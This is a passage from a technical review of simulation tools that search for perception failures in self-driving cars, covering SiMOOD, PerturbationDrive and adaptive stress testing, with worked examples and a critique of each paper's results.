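The fourth step cannot search every possible image, because even at 1,000 by 600 pixels there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million colour images. The researchers instead varied three features of a road picture: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance, and the brightness. They spread 1,000 samples evenly over these features. AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognise those in either lane.

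Only some of these errors caused crashes. When the test car started at 25 mph, 40 m behind a stationary car that AlexNet failed to recognise, the brake did not prevent a collision. At 24 mph and 35 m, an error did not cause a crash. At 27 mph and 45 m, the researchers moved the car in front sideways to where AlexNet could recognise it, and the robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the brake relied on radar at that distance.

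The method assumes that the worst case is a classifier that is always wrong. This is reasonable for a simple braking system, where a correct detection can only help. The assumption is less reliable for a car that keeps replanning its path, because a detector that alternates between finding and losing a pedestrian might cause a collision that would not happen if it were always right or always wrong. Such a case would lie outside the region of uncertainty, so the search would miss it.

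### Scenic and VerifAI

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents VerifAI, a more general toolkit. Users can describe scenes in Scenic, a programming language that some of the same researchers developed. A Scenic program specifies a probability distribution over scenes and any conditions they must meet, and a simulator turns each sampled scene into images.

One program recreates a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car that was going straight through an intersection. Stopped traffic had hidden each car from the other. In words, the program is roughly:

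- Put the test car anywhere along the centre line of its lane.
- Put another car anywhere along the centre line of the left-turn lane.
- Put a stopped car where it blocks the view, up to half a metre to either side of its lane's centre line.
- Put another stopped car 5–8 m behind that one.

Every position within a range is equally likely. The researchers ran many versions of the scene to find out how early a warning from a "smart intersection" must arrive to prevent the crash.

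VerifAI can draw scenes without regard to earlier results, either at random or in an evenly spaced sequence. It can also use the results of earlier runs. Cross-entropy sampling shifts the sampling distribution towards scenes that brought the car closer to failure. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the results and uses it to choose the next scene.

In one experiment, a car had to change lanes to avoid a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change began when the estimate fell below 15 m. VerifAI varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network could not detect the cones in front of an orange car, so the test car changed lanes too late and crashed.

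This failure involves an unlucky combination of two familiar things, cones and a car. VerifAI stores such cases in an error table, with one row per failing scene and one column per parameter, so engineers can look for features the failures share. They can also add images of the failures to the training data. When engineers want varied examples for training, Dreossi and colleagues suggest random or evenly spaced sampling, because searches guided by earlier results tend to find similar ones.

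### Starting from perception errors: SimsV

Pham, Yang and Yang, who built the LiDAR noise test SORBET, also built SimsV, a simulator tool that looks for perception errors before it looks for crashes. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), they used it on version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. SimsV starts with ten scenes in the LGSVL simulator, each containing one random obstacle. It then adds, removes, moves, swaps or rotates obstacles, or changes their speed.

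SimsV keeps an altered scene for further changes if it scores better than the original. The researchers tried two scores: the number of newly activated neurons in Apollo's detection networks, and the average number of obstacles that Apollo missed. The neuron count did little to guide the search, since 300 scenes raised the share of the LiDAR network's neurons that had ever been active from 81% to only 83%. The researchers did not test whether using either score worked better than making random changes.

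Apollo's perception was weak in these five-second scenes. With camera and LiDAR combined, it detected 60% of the obstacles in the median neuron-guided scene. It detected cars in a median of 80% of frames, but pedestrians in only 30%.

The researchers then extended selected scenes to 45 seconds to see whether the errors led to danger. They describe eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four runs in which Apollo did not reach its destination. These add up to 13, although the paper gives the total as 11. The researchers picked scenes with perception errors close to the car or its path, so the figures are not a crash rate.

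In one collision, Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected as the deer crossed. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo did not crash. In another collision, Apollo first planned a path with a pedestrian in view, then stopped detecting the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path that did not account for them. It had detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames over four seconds. It began detecting the pedestrian reliably half a second before the collision, too late to stop.

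It is unclear how far the results apply to real roads. Tuncali and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on simulated images before testing it, but Pham and colleagues describe no such step for Apollo. Some of Apollo's errors may therefore come from the simulator's graphics and artificial laser scans. LGSVL also could not supply Apollo with simulated radar, which might have detected some of the obstacles Apollo missed.

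### Familiar objects and unmeasured changes

A search over scene parameters can find only what engineers have put in the simulator. LGSVL offers 11 pedestrians, five vehicles, one deer and one turkey. The deer is out-of-distribution for Apollo if Apollo's training data contained no deer, but the SimsV study does not establish that. None of these searches could produce an overturned lorry or a fallen ladder unless the simulator had a model of one.

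Most of the parameters describe ordinary road users. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) divides driving scenes into five layers: the road, traffic signs and lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and weather and light. It places Sim-ATAV's search in the layer for moving objects. Sim-ATAV's 2018 scene also included fog, but only as an on-off choice, so the search could not find the density at which the car began to fail. None of these experiments with Sim-ATAV, VerifAI and SimsV tested image noise, dead pixels or a dirty lens.

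Some of the failures may not involve out-of-distribution inputs. SqueezeDet was trained on images from the same simulator that Sim-ATAV used to test it, and the researchers did not measure how much the failing scenes differed from that training data. Errors on familiar inputs are still worth fixing, but they do not show how the detector handles unfamiliar ones.

These searches do not look for the smallest change that causes a hazard either. Robustness measures how close the car came to violating a requirement, not how much the scene differs from an ordinary one. Minimising robustness leads to severe failures, and minimising its absolute value leads to borderline ones. Even a borderline failure may combine an unusual car colour, fog and a running pedestrian, when a slightly faster pedestrian alone would have caused a hazard.

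Dreossi and colleagues describe the cone experiment as a search for "small perturbations" of the scene, but they limited the changes only by setting a range for each parameter, and guided the search by robustness. To find the smallest perturbation, they would also have needed a way to compare different kinds of change, such as painting a car orange and moving it two metres. One alternative is to search for the most probable failure instead of the smallest perturbation.

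A search that finds no failure does not prove the car safe. Tuncali and colleagues note that no algorithm can determine in general whether such a system is safe. A covering array guarantees that the tests include every chosen combination of values, but the car may still fail at a speed or position between those values.

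## Combining image perturbations in CARLA: SiMOOD

SiMOOD changes the camera image and keeps the traffic scene almost the same, whereas Sim-ATAV, VerifAI and SimsV mainly change the objects in a scene. SiMOOD works with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and adds effects such as smoke or condensation to every frame from the simulated camera. An object detector processes the altered frames, and an automatic emergency brake relies on the detector's output. Ferreira and colleagues presented the tool in 2022 at the Pacific Rim International Symposium on Dependable Computing.

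Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues had already tested runtime monitors on fixed sets of images. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), they compared three monitors on 79 data sets and found them no more accurate than one that decides at random. These tests were open-loop, since the images arrived one at a time in random order. Their survey describes an experiment by Haq and others in which simulation revealed several safety violations that open-loop tests had missed.

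### The number of combinations

SiMOOD has 175 perturbations in 15 categories, each with its own intensity levels. The total apparently includes a "no effect" level for each category, which leaves 160 perturbations that change the image. Ferreira and colleagues drew on a study of camera failures in driving, their own 2021 benchmark, and Albumentations, a software library for altering images.

To estimate the number of pairs, choose two of the 15 categories, which can be done in 105 ways, then choose a level for each:

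105 × (160/15)² ≈ 11,900

There are 455 ways to choose three categories, which gives about 552,000 triples. These figures assume every category has the same number of levels, and an uneven split would give fewer combinations. If the 175 perturbations do not include "no effect", there are about 14,300 pairs and 723,000 triples.

The order in which the software applies the perturbations also matters, so there are twice as many pairs and six times as many triples. The last column of the table assumes 40 seconds per run, as in the 2019 Sim-ATAV experiment.

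| Perturbations applied | Combinations | Counting every order | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 160 | 160 | 1.8 hours |
| Two | 11,900 | 23,900 | 11 days |
| Three | 552,000 | 3.3 million | 4.2 years |

Sim-ATAV's covering arrays would shorten the list but would not suit this problem. With about 12 levels per category, including "no effect", covering every pair of levels would take at least 144 runs, which is feasible. But each test sets a level for all 15 categories, and only one level in 12 is "no effect", so a typical test would apply 13 or 14 perturbations to the same image. Few detectors would find anything in it. A search focused on combinations of a few perturbations would be more useful.

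### The genetic algorithm, the simulation and the evaluation

SiMOOD works in three stages. It generates combinations with a genetic algorithm, applies them in the simulator, and evaluates the results.

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, called individuals, and gives each one a score, called its fitness. In SiMOOD, an individual is a combination of perturbations. The algorithm then repeats three operations:

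- Selection chooses individuals to be parents, favouring those with higher fitness.
- Crossover combines parts of two parents to make a new individual.
- Mutation makes a small random change to the new individual.

In an invented example, one parent has smoke at level 6 and noise at level 2. The other has smoke at level 1 and condensation at level 5. Crossover takes the smoke from the first parent and everything else from the second, which gives smoke at level 6 and condensation at level 5. Mutation then lowers the smoke to level 3. If the new individual scores well, it may become a parent in the next generation. This search can work better than random choice if perturbations that each weaken the detector tend to weaken it more when combined.

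In the simulation stage, SiMOOD applies the selected combinations to each 1280 by 720 pixel frame. In the evaluation stage, it records any hazards, the detector's performance, the processing time and the memory used. Altering the images takes an extra 2.7 GB of memory. Ferreira and colleagues suggest parallel processing and data compression to make the tool more efficient.

Engineers can also skip the search and run a scenario with perturbations they choose. This is useful for testing a monitor, because they can run the same scenario with and without the monitor. The survey describes tests of this kind by Stocco and others, who counted both the dangerous situations a monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions. A monitor that stopped the car at any trace of smoke could prevent many dangerous situations but would often intervene unnecessarily.

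### Hazards from single perturbations

The case study used YOLO v6, an object detector from a widely used family. Ferreira and colleagues report three failures from single perturbations. The car crashed into a fallen tree that the detector had missed, and it hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke. Condensation on the camera lens caused a false detection.

Ferreira and colleagues list all three as hazards, but a false detection is only a perception error until the car reacts to it. The car might brake sharply for an object that is not there, which would be dangerous with another vehicle close behind. The researchers do not mention any collision caused this way.

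The tree is an example of novelty, the smoke of distributional shift, and the condensation of a sensor anomaly. Ferreira, in *Safe AI for autonomous vehicles*, also lists noise among SiMOOD's perturbations but not adversarial inputs, so the tool covers four of the five OOD types. He counts 30 transformations instead of 15 categories, perhaps because he grouped them differently or was describing another version.

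Severe sensor faults need a different standard of success. In the 2021 benchmark, "anomaly" refers only to failures that leave an image without usable content, such as a completely black frame. A crash under those conditions shows that the car kept driving without a working camera, not that its detector is weak. Light condensation would count as noise under this stricter definition, because most of the scene remains visible through it.

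### Mild combinations and the order of effects

SiMOOD's most important result is that two perturbations can be more dangerous together than alone. In one example, the detector found the pedestrian under either perturbation alone, but combining them could cause a hazard even at a lower intensity.

For example, suppose a detector needs at least 40% of the normal contrast between a pedestrian and the background. Light smoke and light condensation each leave 60% of the contrast, so the detector can handle either one alone. Together they leave 60% of 60%, or 36%, and the detector misses the pedestrian. Engineers who tested each effect separately would conclude that the detector could tolerate much denser smoke and much heavier condensation than this. Real detectors respond to more than contrast, but separate tests have the same problem.

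Ferreira and colleagues show that combinations of mild perturbations can be dangerous, but their slides don't include the number of mild pairs they tested or the share that led to a crash. Without those figures, engineers cannot tell whether testing perturbations one at a time misses a few hazards or most of them.

The order of the perturbations also affected the outcome, although the differences between the images were subtle. For example, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it removes much of the noise already in an image but none of the noise added afterwards.

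On a real car, physics largely determines the order of perturbations. Smoke affects the light before it reaches the camera, condensation affects it at the lens, and noise arises in the sensor. Adding smoke to an image that already has sensor noise therefore doesn't match any real situation. If every perturbation had one physically correct place in the sequence, the search could discard half of the ordered pairs and five-sixths of the ordered triples. It would also avoid reporting crashes that occur only when the perturbations are applied in an impossible order.

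### What the fitness function rewards

The genetic algorithm's fitness function determines whether SiMOOD searches for mild combinations of perturbations or finds them by chance. Ferreira and colleagues do not define the function in the paper's abstract or in the text of their slides, so which of these SiMOOD does remains unverified.

The choice makes a large difference, as the pedestrian example from the first section shows. The car in that example travels at 12 m/s and collides if the detector misses the pedestrian in seven or more frames. Suppose a search has tried these three perturbations:

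| Perturbation | Total intensity | Missed frames | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 1 | 0 | 8 m |
| Light smoke and light condensation | 4 | 7 | −0.4 m |
| Heavy smoke | 9 | 16 | −11.2 m |

A fitness function that rewards missed frames or a low safety margin would favour the heavy smoke. One that rewards only low intensity would favour the noise, which is harmless. A function would favour the light smoke and condensation, the smallest dangerous change, only if it rewarded low intensity among perturbations that cause a crash.

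Other evolutionary tools use different fitness functions. *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) describes a genetic algorithm for CARLA that scores scenarios by distance, time, speed and the likelihood of a collision, which steers it towards dangerous scenes. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (2024) presents TM-EVO, whose fitness function combines several measures to find small changes that fool an object detector. An evolutionary search can therefore look for small changes if its fitness function is designed to favour them.

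The descriptions of SiMOOD do not mention a search for the smallest change. Ferreira and colleagues refer in their abstract to "the most relevant" perturbations that can lead to hazards. ANITI's *Webinaire* (2023), an announcement from a Toulouse research institute, describes the goal as finding "common visual perturbations" that may cause failures. A common perturbation can be large; heavy rain, for example, is common in some places.

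In one experiment in the slides, Ferreira and colleagues counted the unique individuals that the algorithm generated for each value of a parameter ω, with different population sizes and numbers of generations. The slides do not define ω. It might balance intensity against another goal, or it might equally control how varied the combinations are. The experiment produced 440 individuals, fewer than 2% of the estimated number of ordered pairs.

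On this evidence, SiMOOD should not count as a search for minimal perturbations. Engineers who need such a search can check the fitness function in SiMOOD's public code. They can also take a combination that causes a crash and lower its intensities one level at a time, repeating the run after each change, until any further one-level reduction would prevent the crash. A smaller combination that also causes a crash might still exist.

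### The tenfold saving in time

Ferreira and colleagues claim that SiMOOD can cut the time needed to find a set of hazards by a factor of at least ten. They give emergency braking as an example, but they do not name the method they compared SiMOOD with in the abstract.

If the baseline was testing every combination, a tenfold saving would be modest. At 40 seconds per run, searching ordered triples for hazards would still take about five months. Random testing could also find some hazards long before it had covered every combination.

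Finding hazards in a tenth as many runs as random search would be more impressive, but it is possible only if hazards are fairly rare. If 5% of random combinations cause a hazard, random search needs about 200 runs to find ten hazards. SiMOOD would have to find them in 20, so half of its runs would have to cause a hazard. If 20% of random combinations cause a hazard, random search needs only about 50 runs. Even a perfect search needs ten, so SiMOOD could reduce the number of runs by at most a factor of five.

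The share of hazardous combinations depends heavily on the intensity of the perturbations. Almost any search will find crashes among images that hide the whole road, so the number of hazards found per hour is a weak measure of a search method. A better comparison would give SiMOOD and a random search the same number of runs and count the distinct hazards each found at low intensity.

### Comparison with earlier tools

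In their abstract, Ferreira and colleagues present SiMOOD as a tool that finds the OOD perturbations most relevant to hazards in perception systems. They contrast it with work on finding control failures or specific perception problems, such as adversarial inputs and novelty.

The contrast is accurate for some earlier tools. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) also used a genetic algorithm, but it changed the manoeuvres of other road users instead of the camera image. Boloor and others, whom Ferreira and colleagues cite, studied attacks on driving models that steer directly from camera images. Neither project combined everyday image problems such as smoke and a wet lens.

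It is less fair to Dreossi and colleagues, whom the SiMOOD researchers also cite. Dreossi's team tested an emergency brake on ordinary road images, not adversarial or novel ones, and the failures began in perception. Sim-ATAV also traced crashes to perception errors, and its 2018 scene included fog. SiMOOD was therefore not the first tool to connect ordinary changes in an image to a crash.

SiMOOD differs from Sim-ATAV, VerifAI and SimsV by offering a wider range of image effects, including lens and sensor faults, and by searching over combinations of them. But the other three vary the traffic much more, so all four tools could miss a crash that depends on both a wet lens and a fast pedestrian.

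### One detector in one scenario

Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one detector, on variations of a single scenario. The fallen tree, for example, may be a problem for YOLO v6 but not for a detector trained on pictures of fallen trees. They also list a requirement of at least 16 MB of available memory, but presumably mean 16 GB, since the perturbations alone need 2.7 GB.

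The effects may also be unrealistic. Real smoke hides distant objects more than near ones. If visibility is 50 m, meaning that an object at that distance keeps only 2% of its contrast, a pedestrian keeps about 4% at 40 m and about 31% at 15 m. An effect applied evenly to the finished image, without regard to distance, would hide the pedestrian just as much at 15 m as at 40 m. The car in the pedestrian example needs 12 m to stop, so it might stop in time in real smoke but crash in artificial smoke.

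Effects added to camera images also do not show how smoke or water would affect LiDAR and radar. A car with several sensors might still detect the pedestrian, although smoke can interfere with LiDAR too. For novelty, it matters whether the new object exists in the simulated world or only in the image. A tree that exists only in the image cannot stop a car, so the software would need a separate rule to decide when a crash had occurred. Ferreira and colleagues do not explain in their slides how they added the tree.

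The smoke test is also narrower than the problem that led to Zoox's recall, because a car could detect a pedestrian through smoke and still drive into a fire scene.

SiMOOD does not appear to have had a major extension. The later survey by Ferreira and colleagues cites it as one of the sources for its list of threats and as an example of using a simulator to create different driving conditions, but does not describe a newer version. Other researchers have since built tools for similar effects. *HazSim* (2025) presents an urban driving simulator that can generate 70 types of hazard, including heavy rain and raindrops on the lens. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), like SiMOOD, combines image perturbations with evolutionary algorithms, and it works with more than one simulator.

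## Raising one perturbation until the car fails: PerturbationDrive

PerturbationDrive applies one image effect at a time and can raise its intensity until the car fails, whereas SiMOOD searches among mixtures of effects. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) presented PerturbationDrive and tested two models with it in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They described an extended version in *PerturbationDrive*.

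### Thirty-eight ways to alter an image

The researchers first searched two databases for abstracts that mentioned deep neural networks, image perturbation and driver assistance, and found 2,943 papers. They ranked the papers by citations and date, then worked down the list and added each new perturbation to a catalogue. They stopped when ten papers in a row had added nothing. The catalogue has 38 categories from 20 sources.

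The list collects perturbations that researchers have tried. Several of the sources concern image classifiers or ways of enlarging a training set, so some of the effects have no obvious cause on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues grouped the categories by appearance and method of computation, but the table sorts them by the five OOD types.

| OOD type | Categories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson, impulse and speckle noise; JPEG artefacts; motion, zoom and Gaussian blur; low-pass filter; pixelation; elastic distortion | 11 |
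| Distributional shift | Snow, fog, brightness, contrast, saturation; two kinds of generative model that restyle the image | 7 |
| Sensor anomaly | Defocus, frosted glass, splatter, black rectangles, dotted lines, zigzag lines, false colour, white balance, greyscale, scaling, shifting, rotation, shear | 13 |
| Novelty | None | 0 |
| Adversarial input | None | 0 |
| No clear type | Sharpening, blending of image regions, reflection, edge overlay, phase scrambling, histogram equalisation, fewer colours | 7 |

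The categories of some perturbations are debatable. For example, shifting or rotating the image resembles the effect of a camera knocked out of position, which makes it a sensor anomaly, but the original studies mostly used it to vary training images.

The researchers dropped six categories before testing. Shear, rotation and reflection could distort an image so much that even a person could not drive by it. One of the two generative models needs input images that match its training data, and the other often adds unrealistic textures and colours. Zoom blur took 95.6 milliseconds per frame, but a simulator running at 30 frames per second allows only 33.3. A slow filter delays the car's reactions and can cause failures unrelated to the images the model receives.

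### Two modes and five levels

In open-loop tests, PerturbationDrive alters each image in a data set and compares the model's output with the correct answer, or with the model's own output on the original image. In closed-loop tests, it alters each camera frame from a simulator before passing it to the driving model, then logs the model's commands and any failure. The first version worked with the Udacity simulator and a simulator of Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. The 2026 version also works with CARLA.

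Each perturbation has five intensity levels. The researchers strengthened a filter until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum just below that point, and divided the range into equal steps. For the 2026 version, three people independently judged the limit by whether a person could still tell from the image how to drive. A failure within this range is informative because a person could still have interpreted the image.

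*PerturbationDrive* describes what it calls a greedy procedure for closed-loop tests:

1. Apply a perturbation at a low intensity and run the scenario.
2. If the car passes, raise the intensity and run the scenario again.
3. If the car fails, or has passed at every level, move on to the next perturbation.

The tool records the settings of every run, including the level at which the car failed. If ρ(k) is the safety margin at level k, this level is

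k* = min { k : ρ(k) ≤ 0 }

The perturbation at level k* is minimal along one axis, measured by intensity, because the car passed at every lower level. If the margin only falls as intensity rises, the exact threshold lies above level k* − 1 and no higher than level k*, and the car would also fail at every level above k*.

Neither conclusion holds if the margin can recover. The invented car from the first section travels at 12 m/s and crashes if it misses the pedestrian for seven frames. Suppose smoke of intensity s causes 4 × s missed frames. Suppose also that once s reaches 1.9, the software detects poor visibility and slows the car to 6 m/s before it comes within 20 m of the pedestrian. At that speed the car needs 3 m to stop and travels 0.6 m per frame.

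| Smoke intensity | Speed | Missed frames | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 m/s | 4 | 3.2 m |
| 1.75 | 12 m/s | 7 | −0.4 m |
| 2 | 6 m/s | 8 | 12.2 m |
| 3 | 6 m/s | 12 | 9.8 m |
| 4 | 6 m/s | 16 | 7.4 m |
| 5 | 6 m/s | 20 | 5.0 m |

The car passes at all five levels, so the procedure finds no failure, although smoke of intensity 1.75 causes a collision. Finer steps would make such a failure easier to find but require more runs.

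### The two models and their failures

The 2025 experiments did not use early stopping. The researchers tested every perturbation at all five levels.

At the component level, the researchers tested SegFormer, a network that assigns a class such as "road" or "vehicle" to each pixel. The test images came from Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated street scenes. The researchers measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and correct labels for a class overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Averaged over the classes, SegFormer's IoU was 0.66 on unaltered images. The researchers left out scaling and shifting for this model because they would have had to distort the correct labels to match.

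At the system level, they tested DAVE-2, a small network that converts a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. They trained it in both simulators on recordings of a human driver, and with unaltered images it completed all ten test roads in each. They ran each perturbation 50 times per simulator, once on each of the ten roads at each of five levels. A run failed if the car left its lane or had not finished after 200 seconds.

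The table averages the results within the researchers' own groups. It counts higher and lower saturation separately, as they did.

| Group | SegFormer's mean IoU | DAVE-2 failures in Udacity | DAVE-2 failures in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.50 | 13% | 1% |
| Blur and focus | 0.60 | 10% | 4% |
| Weather and light | 0.63 | 33% | 14% |
| Distortion | 0.58 | 23% | 5% |
| Scaling and shifting | Not tested | 55% | 45% |
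| Graphic patterns | 0.65 | 16% | 18% |
| Colour and tone | 0.61 | 38% | 25% |

For SegFormer, the worst perturbations were impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels, and blending image regions. Both lowered its average IoU to 0.41, and to about 0.2 at their most damaging level. For DAVE-2 in Udacity, the worst were image shifts (80% of runs failed), false colour (76%) and snow (70%). In Donkey Car, scaling, phase scrambling and higher saturation each caused 54% of runs to fail.

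How much a perturbation harmed one model was a poor guide to how much it harmed the other. Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for SegFormer but caused only two of DAVE-2's 100 runs to fail. Snow barely affected SegFormer, whose IoU fell to 0.64, yet it caused 35 of DAVE-2's 50 runs in Udacity to fail. The two models do different tasks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of closed-loop driving from the difference between the models. A cleaner test would also measure DAVE-2's steering errors on recorded images.

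The results also differed between the two simulators. Snow caused 70% of runs to fail in Udacity but 4% in Donkey Car, and false colour caused 76% to fail in Udacity but 18% in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the overall difference comes from the cars' physics, because Udacity simulates wheel friction while Donkey Car moves the vehicle by a simpler rule. Physics may be only part of the explanation, because the simulated roads also look different and DAVE-2 was trained on different images in each.

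About a quarter of the failures in each simulator were timeouts. A car that crawls or stops in its lane may endanger traffic behind it, but a timeout alone doesn't establish a hazard. Higher saturation was among the worst perturbations in Donkey Car, but all 27 failures it caused were timeouts, and the car never left its lane. Phase scrambling caused the most lane departures there, with 21.

Even in runs that passed, the car could drive unsteadily. The researchers measured jitter, which is how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to the lane's width. Zigzag lines across the image caused no failures in either simulator, but average jitter in Udacity rose from 2.8% to 17.4%. Under a procedure that stops only at a failure, zigzag lines would count as harmless at every level.

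### Retraining on altered images

The researchers then tested whether training on altered images would prepare the models for weather effects the simulators generated. They trained SegFormer for one more pass on altered images of a street that was new to it. On the test street, its IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog, from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, and from 0.66 to 0.72 in clear weather.

The researchers gave DAVE-2 extra training in the Udacity simulator. The model drove two new roads with altered images while a conventional controller, which followed the known course of the road, calculated the correct commands without carrying them out. The researchers trained DAVE-2 on these commands for one pass, then tested it on 15 other roads, some deliberately too hard for the original model.

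| Conditions | Roads completed before | Roads completed after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |
| Moonlight | 21% | 78% |
| Starlight | 21% | 78% |
| Dark and overcast | 5% (probably 50%) | 85% |

The 5% is probably a misprint. The paper lists only seven failures for that condition, which on 14 or 15 roads means a success rate of about 50%. The largest gain that Lambertenghi and colleagues report, 80 percentage points, depends on this number. Without it, the largest gain is 57 points, in moonlight and starlight. Each road accounts for about seven points, so the seven-point gain at dawn comes from a single road.

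The altered images may not account for all of the improvement. Both models also trained on new scenes, and both improved in clear weather. The researchers did not retrain either model on the same scenes without perturbations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra data. The fog and snow tests were also not entirely new to the models, since the set of filters included both. The rain results are stronger evidence because the 2025 set had no rain filter.

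Retraining made DAVE-2 drive less smoothly in every condition except fog. In clear weather, its jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

### Effects that move and effects that target

In the 2025 version, the filters processed each frame separately. Real dirt or water on a lens stays in roughly the same place from one frame to the next, so it can hide the same object long enough to affect the car's driving. The 2026 version adds two kinds of effect that change over time. One overlays a video clip of rain, snow, smoke, glare or birds on the camera image. The other simulates raindrops or snowflakes on the lens and updates the position, size and speed of each one at every frame.

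Another addition changes only part of the image. The tool uses Grad-CAM, a method for estimating which pixels most influence a network's output, to produce a map of importance. It turns the map into a mask M, for example by selecting the most important tenth of the pixels. An earlier draft of *PerturbationDrive* gives the formula for the altered image:

I* = M ⊙ Î + (1 − M) ⊙ I

I is the original image, Î is the same image with a filter applied to all of it, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result uses the filtered pixel where M is 1 and the original pixel where M is 0. The tool can also select the least important pixels or a random set of the same size. If blurring the most important tenth of the pixels makes the car leave its lane but blurring a random tenth does not, the location of the damage matters as well as its extent.

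These effects come close to adversarial inputs, since they use knowledge of the model to decide which parts of the image to alter. But the tool does not adjust the blur or noise itself to cause the largest error, so they are weaker than a fully optimised attack. Bird clips could count as novelty for a model with no bird class, although a clip has no position in the simulated world, so the car cannot hit it.

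### What the joint search optimises

The 2026 version can also search over roads and perturbations together. Each test has four parameters: the number of turns, the average curvature of the road, the type of perturbation and its intensity level. The search uses NSGAII-DT, an evolutionary algorithm that optimizes for several objectives at once. By default, it makes up to 7,500 runs of 30 seconds each, or about 62 hours of simulated driving.

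The search algorithm explores by taking small steps up or down, but types of perturbation have no natural order. The researchers therefore ranked 49 perturbations by how often they made DAVE-2 fail, over ten roads and five levels, so that a small step leads to a perturbation of similar strength. This order may not hold for another model or simulator. In the 2025 results, for example, snow would rank near the top in Udacity but near the bottom in Donkey Car.

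The search maximises the car's average and greatest distance from the lane centre and the time before it fails. It also minimises a "criticality indicator", which depends on outcomes such as timeouts. *PerturbationDrive* does not explain why a later failure is better, and it does not define the indicator precisely enough to show whether a low value means a safe run or a dangerous one.

None of the four goals rewards low intensity, so the search does not favor thin fog over thick fog if thick fog pushes the car further from its lane. Engineers could add low intensity as a fifth goal, since intensity is already one of the parameters. The tool would then look for mild perturbations that cause failures on some road, though each test would still use only one perturbation. The 2026 paper describes the search but reports no results from it, so any advantage over random testing is unknown.

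### Flat filters and unequal scales

The static filters ignore distance, as an evenly applied smoke effect would in SiMOOD. The fog filter fades both the lane markings just ahead and the next bend. Because the smoke clips lie on top of everything else in the image, they can't show a plume that rises behind a parked car and fills more of the view as the test car approaches, which is closer to what the Zoox robotaxi encountered.

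A shifted image looks much like the view from a car that is off-centre in its lane, so a model that steers to correct the offset may be responding sensibly to a misleading image. The high failure rate shows that DAVE-2 depends on a correctly aligned camera, but it is a poor measure of how well the model copes with unfamiliar scenes.

As in the corruption benchmarks, the same intensity level can mean different amounts of distortion for different perturbations. The top level of each static filter is roughly the most a person can still handle, but the levels below it are evenly spaced only in the filter's own settings. Halfway up the scale, fog might be barely noticeable while blur is already severe. For the video clips, even the top level isn't comparable, because their scale runs from 20% to 100% opacity regardless of what a person can still see.

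DAVE-2 is also much simpler than the software in a robotaxi. It takes a single camera image as input and has no list of objects or separate planner. A more complex system might use LiDAR when the camera image is poor, or keep track of a pedestrian through a few missed frames, but it would also have more components that could fail. *PerturbationDrive*'s thresholds for DAVE-2 therefore can't replace tests of such a system. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also found that results from recorded data did not consistently carry over to a full-scale vehicle.

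## Finding the most likely failure: adaptive stress testing and perception error models

PerturbationDrive's intensity levels can't show whether thin fog is a smaller change than strong blur. Probability puts both on a common scale. If dense fog occurs on one drive in 100 and severe blur on one in 10,000, a crash caused by the fog is the more urgent problem, however many pixels each changes. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail.

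Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure rather than the one with the lowest robustness. It does so because a search that controls other road users can easily force an unavoidable crash, as in Sim-ATAV's intersection test. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) and apply it to a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

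### The objective and the reward

A disturbance is anything random that affects the system, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The search chooses one disturbance, x, at each time step and tries to solve this problem:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), subject to s_T ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, p is the probability of the disturbance in that state, T is the final step, and E is the set of failures.

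The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the actions are disturbances, and the rewards are:

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance, which is lower for less likely disturbances
- 0 at the end if the system has failed
- −α at the end if it has not, where α is a large penalty

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failing sequence earns the most reward. Some versions also subtract from the reward the distance by which the system avoided failure, which helps the program distinguish near misses from safe runs.

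In an invented example, a tracker follows a car through two laser scans. In each scan, there is no rain with probability 0.80, light rain with probability 0.15, or heavy rain with probability 0.05. Light rain removes 10 laser points from the car and heavy rain removes 25. The tracker fails if it has lost at least 20 points by the end of the second scan. The penalty α is 10.

| Rain in the two scans | Points removed | Does the tracker fail? | Probability | Total reward |
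|---|---|---|---|---|
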